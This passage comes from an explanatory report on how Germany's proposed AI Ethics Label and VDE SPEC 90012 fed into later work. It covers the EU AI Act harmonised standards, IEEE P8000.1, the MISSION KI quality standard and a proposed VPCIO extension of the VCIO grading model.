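These similarities are weak evidence of influence. For instance, most of the seven documents include the demand for explanations. And the specification's writers had used the Commission's proposal for the act, so any borrowing between the two more likely went from the act to the specification.

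### The standards in late 2026

The Commission originally asked for the harmonised standards by autumn 2025. When it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In his September 2025 presentation, Hallensleben also blamed participants who put their own interests above a timely compromise, and mentioned attempts to renegotiate the AI Act through the standards.

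In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Under one of these measures, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 was to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

| Document | Subject | Stage |
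|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026 and later cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft standard listed by DIN with the date January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Under development in July 2026 |

DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary below it describes transparency. The draft is dated January 2027, so this part will almost certainly miss the late 2026 target.

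CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reports that EN 18286 was the first standard published in support of the act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. Companies that follow it are therefore presumed to conform to the requirements it covers.

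The standard sets out how a provider of AI systems should organise its quality management. It is very different from the AI Ethics Label because it covers the company's procedures and gives buyers no way to compare products. The AI Ethics Impact Group had warned in 2020 that firms could use good procedures as a fig leaf. JTC 21 plans to add standards on the systems themselves, including prEN 18229, but these were not finished when the first one took effect.

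The EU has meanwhile changed the timetable. The act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026) approved a regulation amending the act in June 2026.

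### Who writes the standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory, an organisation that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make minutes and working documents public and ensure a better balance of interests. According to Euronews, the organisation had found that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of the members working on AI in the French national standards body, 50% in the British and 58% in the Dutch. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025.

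The Commission replied in February 2026 that standardisation is a private activity, and that it monitors the work but doesn't draft the texts. It considered it reasonable for industry to have a central role, because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This only partly answers the complaint, because Corporate Europe Observatory was also concerned about consultants who don't disclose their clients, and the survey may have counted some of them as independent experts.

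On transparency, the Commission said it did not hold information on the experts' affiliations. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In April 2026, the Ombudsman wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important issues remained, and asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could require more openness.

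The same confidentiality makes the German proposal hard to trace further. JTC 21's minutes might show who proposed the characterisation project, whether anyone argued for the VCIO model and why the observables disappeared, but they are not public.

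## Did the label survive in practice?

The label seems never to have reached the market. VDE planned to turn VDE SPEC 90012 into a product label, the AI Trust Label, but no product carrying it could be found. However, companies can now use the VCIO model to assess their own AI systems under the MISSION KI quality standard, a voluntary German scheme for low-risk AI released in November 2025. The result is a pass or fail and a written report, not a row of letter ratings for buyers to compare.

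### How would the AI Trust Label have worked?

Hallensleben explained in his 2023 lecture at HLRS how a company would get the label. It would join an "AI Trust Alliance", sign a licence agreement and register its product. It could then evaluate the product against VDE SPEC 90012 in-house and declare the result itself, or hire an approved certification body to audit the product and issue a certificate. Once the product qualified, the company could use the label, and the product would appear in a database.

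Unlike in the AI Ethics Impact Group's 2020 proposal, the choice between self-declaration and an audit apparently did not depend on the grade, so a company could have given its own product an A for fairness. A buyer could not have told a self-declared A from an audited one unless the label or the database showed who had done the assessment.

Another problem is that the label is voluntary. A company whose AI system gets a D for transparency has little reason to join an alliance and sign a licence agreement to tell its customers so, whereas refrigerator manufacturers must show their EU energy grade, however bad it is. The group had wanted legislation to change this, but the AI Act does not require companies to display such grades.

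Hallensleben offered companies a different incentive. He expected many labelled products to also conform to the AI Act under Articles 40 and 41. Those articles give legal effect to harmonised standards and to the Commission's common specifications. VDE SPEC 90012 is neither, so the label could not have given companies this benefit unless the specification's legal status changed.

At the time of the lecture, fifteen months after VDE had published the specification, Hallensleben's slides still described the alliance as "under construction".

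### What became of the Franco-German label?

On 10 October 2022, VDE agreed with the French research programme Confiance.ai to create a joint label by 2023. According to VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), the label would start in France and Germany and later spread to the rest of Europe. The French participants included Airbus, Renault and Thales, and the German participants included TÜV SÜD and the four other companies that had helped write VDE SPEC 90012. Hallensleben predicted that only products with the label would ultimately succeed, even outside Europe.

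The label does not seem to have appeared in 2023. Confiance.ai ended in 2024. In November of that year, VDE and IRT SystemX, which had coordinated Confiance.ai, issued a joint specification with two new partners, the engineering association IEEE and the French organisation Positive AI. In its announcement, the IEEE Standards Association (2024) still referred to an "upcoming label" and invited companies to help develop it. It did not mention the 2022 agreement or explain the delay. The partners may have tried out a label without publicising it, but they had clearly not established one by then.

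The joint specification is nevertheless good evidence that VDE's work had influence outside Germany. The IEEE Standards Association names VDE SPEC 90012 as one of the specification's three bases, along with IEEE's own certification programme for AI ethics and Positive AI's framework. The specification also keeps the central idea of the 2020 label, because it grades a system separately on each of six principles instead of giving a single pass or fail.

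The principles are closer to those of the EU's expert group on AI than to VDE's. Environmental well-being has moved from fairness to a principle it shares with social well-being. Accountability, one of VDE's five values, is missing from the list.

The partners then gave their text to IEEE as the starting point for an international standard, P8000.1. The current version restores accountability and assigns seven scores. IEEE reports that the working group approved a first draft in April 2026, and says the method is intended to be the basis for a rating service and a certification programme. The project was still active in June 2026, when IEEE approved a revised description of it, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness*.

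P8000.1 is therefore the most likely way that something like the AI Ethics Label could still appear. But IEEE's draft would let assessors select criteria to match regional norms, legal systems and cultural values, whereas VDE's scheme measures every product the same way. The same product could then get different scores in Germany and Japan, which would make the scores more relevant locally but harder to compare.

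TÜV SÜD, which had supported VDE's work, now sells its own test mark for low-risk AI. It can do this without waiting for an alliance to agree on a common label. PresseBox reports that the company uses test programmes for particular applications, such as mobile robots that coordinate their routes inside a factory, and considers energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety.

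### How does the MISSION KI standard work?

MISSION KI was a German government initiative that ran from May 2023 to December 2025 under acatech, the National Academy of Science and Engineering. In November 2023 acatech announced through the science news service idw that the initiative would develop and try out standards for testing AI, then use them to define a voluntary seal of quality. The six partners included VDE and the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS).

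Two years later, the partners presented a quality standard and an online testing portal in Berlin. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) promises companies "structured proof of quality" in the form of a test report and does not mention a seal. The standard is for AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, especially those of start-ups and smaller companies.

The OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes the assessment in detail. The OECD does not vet such entries. A company proceeds as follows:

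1. It describes the use case, including the system's purpose, main components, interfaces and operating conditions.
2. It carries out a protection needs analysis, which determines how critical each requirement is for this use. The need is typically high, moderate or low. Reliability always matters, but other values can drop out wholly or partly under defined conditions.
3. It grades the system with a catalogue that follows the VCIO model. Each observable has a grade from A to D, where D means that the system does not meet the requirement. The company backs its answers with documents and technical tests.
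4. It compares the combined grade for each criterion with the minimum that the protection need demands. A high need demands an A.
5. It writes a report. It can also ask an outside body to validate the result, but does not have to.

One of the OECD's examples is an AI system that optimises electricity distribution. Non-discrimination matters little there because the decisions rest on technical parameters, but operators and authorities must be able to see why the system sent power where it did. If the company therefore decides that the need for explainability is high, a system that gets a B for that criterion fails, even with an A for everything else. VDE SPEC 90012 would have averaged the B with the other grades for transparency.

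This comes close to the minimum-requirements rule that the AI Ethics Impact Group had recommended, except that the minimum varies with the use. It is unclear how strict the rule is, because the OECD's entry contains two versions of it. The description of the finished standard applies the comparison to each criterion. Another passage, which seems to date from the development phase, applies it to each of the six values, so a good criterion might again make up for a bad one. The entry also doesn't explain how the answers within a criterion combine into one grade.

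A pass means only that the measures the company has documented appear appropriate for the needs it has identified. The OECD calls this a "plausibility check", and the standard does not quantify the remaining risk. The result applies only to the version the company assessed, and it lapses if the system's purpose changes, if the company modifies the system significantly, or if outside conditions shift, for example because the data it processes in use has drifted from what it was built for.

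The protection needs analysis serves the same purpose as the group's risk matrix, which VDE SPEC 90012 had left out. But in a self-assessment, the company rather than a regulator sets the target and then grades itself against it, so a company that underestimates the harm its system could do will find the test easier to pass. Companies can drop a value only under defined conditions, which limits this freedom, and an outside validator could limit it further.

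The result is also harder for buyers to use when comparing products. VDE expects public authorities to compare AI products by the standard's uniform criteria, which could work if they read the reports. But a pass alone means only that a system met the requirements of its particular use. If two systems both get a B for explainability, one may pass while the other fails because its use requires an A.

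### What did MISSION KI take from VDE SPEC 90012?

The OECD names three main sources for the catalogue of test criteria: VDE SPEC 90012, Fraunhofer IAIS's AI test catalogue, and the AIC4, a set of criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. This is direct evidence that VDE's specification influenced a later scheme. The catalogue also keeps the four VCIO levels under their original names, although its grades run from A to D instead of A to G.

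The protection needs analysis probably came from Fraunhofer. Fraunhofer IAIS (2021) had already included a "Schutzbedarfsanalyse", the German term for such an analysis, in its guide to designing trustworthy AI, a year before VDE published a specification without one. The choice of values also looks more like Fraunhofer's than VDE's:

| VDE SPEC 90012 | Fraunhofer IAIS | MISSION KI |
|---|---|---|
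| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency |
| Fairness | Fairness | Non-discrimination |
| Reliability | Reliability | Reliability |
| Privacy | Data protection | Data quality, protection and management |
| Accountability | No separate dimension | No separate value |
| No separate value | Autonomy and control | Human supervision and control |
| No separate value | Safety and security | AI-specific cybersecurity |

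All six of Fraunhofer's dimensions have a close counterpart in the MISSION KI standard. However, the OECD traces the standard's values to the ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group, so the resemblance may come from a common source. The AIC4's contribution is harder to identify because the OECD lists the catalogue as a source without linking it to particular criteria.

The MISSION KI standard no longer treats two of the 2020 label's six values, accountability and environmental sustainability, as separate values. Accountability is covered at most in part, for example by the criterion on traceability and documentation. The standard has no criteria for environmental sustainability or supply chain conditions, although VDE SPEC 90012 covered both under fairness. MISSION KI thus adopted the group's method but narrowed the range of ethical questions.

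The IEEE Standards Association's account of the standard's origins differs slightly from the OECD's. In the association's 2024 announcement, Ravi Subramaniam, one of its directors, said that MISSION KI had used IEEE's joint specification with VDE, IRT SystemX and Positive AI. The OECD does not list this specification among the three main sources. Both accounts could be true, because the joint specification draws on VDE SPEC 90012. However, IEEE had an interest in showing that others were using its work.

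### Has anyone used the standard?

There is little public evidence of use so far. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) tried out test methods for MISSION KI on five medical and healthcare applications in its *TrustifAI* project. There seem to be no public results from these trials or lists of systems that have passed. The OECD's catalogue had no use cases for the standard in January 2026, but the standard had been published only two months earlier, and companies have no particular reason to report to the OECD.

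The testing portal is open source, so a company can carry out the whole assessment without registering with anyone. This makes the standard cheaper to try than the AI Trust Label, which would have required a membership and a licence, but it also means there may be no record of the companies that use it successfully.

VDE itself now sells help with the assessment. Its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a workshop to introduce the standard and analyse the customer's use case. VDE and the customer then take turns working on the assessment and document the results together. The customer gets a report on how far the system meets the requirements and where it could improve. VDE suggests that this can increase customers' trust and reduce a manufacturer's liability risks.

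This is closer to consulting than to the outside audit Hallensleben planned for the label. A consultant who knows the standard well may find problems that a small company would miss, but the customer helps write its own report. But VDE still presents its earlier work, VDE SPEC 90012, as one of four "building blocks" for demonstrating trust in AI.

### Can the VCIO model be repaired?

*Implementing AI ethics* (2025), by Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), proposes an extended version of the model. Rafaela Hillerbrand had also co-written the group's 2020 report. The extended version takes most of its criteria for accountability, privacy and reliability from VDE SPEC 90012 and is meant to correct two weaknesses.

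Martin and colleagues see a missing step between values and criteria. They regard a value as a desirable state, such as well-being, which does not specify how to act. They therefore add principles, which guide action, and call the result the VPCIO model. Its only values are well-being, justice and understanding. Transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability become principles that serve these values.

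The extra level allows for questions that VDE had not asked. For instance, under the principle of enhancing autonomy, an assessor asks whether a system encourages its users to make their own decisions. To earn an A, a system must fully support autonomous decisions. For a robot that searches for radiological hazards, this means the operator gets all the relevant information and can reject the robot's suggestion as easily as accept it.

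The other weakness is in how grades are combined, and the proposal on this point matters more for a label. In VDE SPEC 90012, only a G counts as a failure on a negative anchor indicator, but Martin and colleagues argue that a D may already be unacceptable in some uses. In their hypothetical example, the robot's developer has only partly defined its measures against attacks, which earns a D where the use requires at least a C. The criterion also gets a D, but averaging raises the grade to a C for the principle of robustness, then to a B for the broader principle of preventing harm and a B for well-being.

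They propose instead that such a failure carry through to the top, so that well-being also gets a D. They attribute the averaging to both the 2020 report and the specification, but the group had recommended the minimum-requirements rule, which would have kept the D. By 2023, Hallensleben had also considered a stricter anchor. In his lecture, the question about the data's origin was a negative anchor, and a grade from E to G could apparently count as a failure.

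Martin and colleagues do not want every failure to carry through. They compare two invented cases of discrimination:

- An app that swaps faces in photographs produces worse pictures when one person is white and the other is a person of colour.
- The search robot detects people of colour with a probability of 50% and other people with a probability of 95%.

Both systems fail the criterion of fairness during development. For the app, which people use for private entertainment, Martin and colleagues suggest it could be reasonable to average the failure with other grades, as long as the low grade for non-discrimination remains visible. For the robot, which may have to find people in a contaminated area, they think the failure should decide the overall grade for justice.

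They also want the grades to reflect different people's needs. The robot's operator must be able to understand its results while it is working, but a civilian in the danger zone mainly needs to know that an AI system is in use and why. A single question about transparency could hide a failure to meet one of these needs, so they suggest asking separate questions or applying the stricter requirement.

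These changes would make a grade more meaningful for a particular use, but the label would no longer describe a system regardless of its use. The search robot would need a new assessment if its owner wanted to use it to guard a warehouse. The cases are thought experiments, and the tables of observables are incomplete, so nobody yet knows whether different assessors would reach the same grades. Martin and colleagues assume that another body will decide which indicators are negative anchors. That body would face the same negotiations that the AI Ethics Impact Group left to standards committees in 2020, and would have to repeat them for each kind of use.
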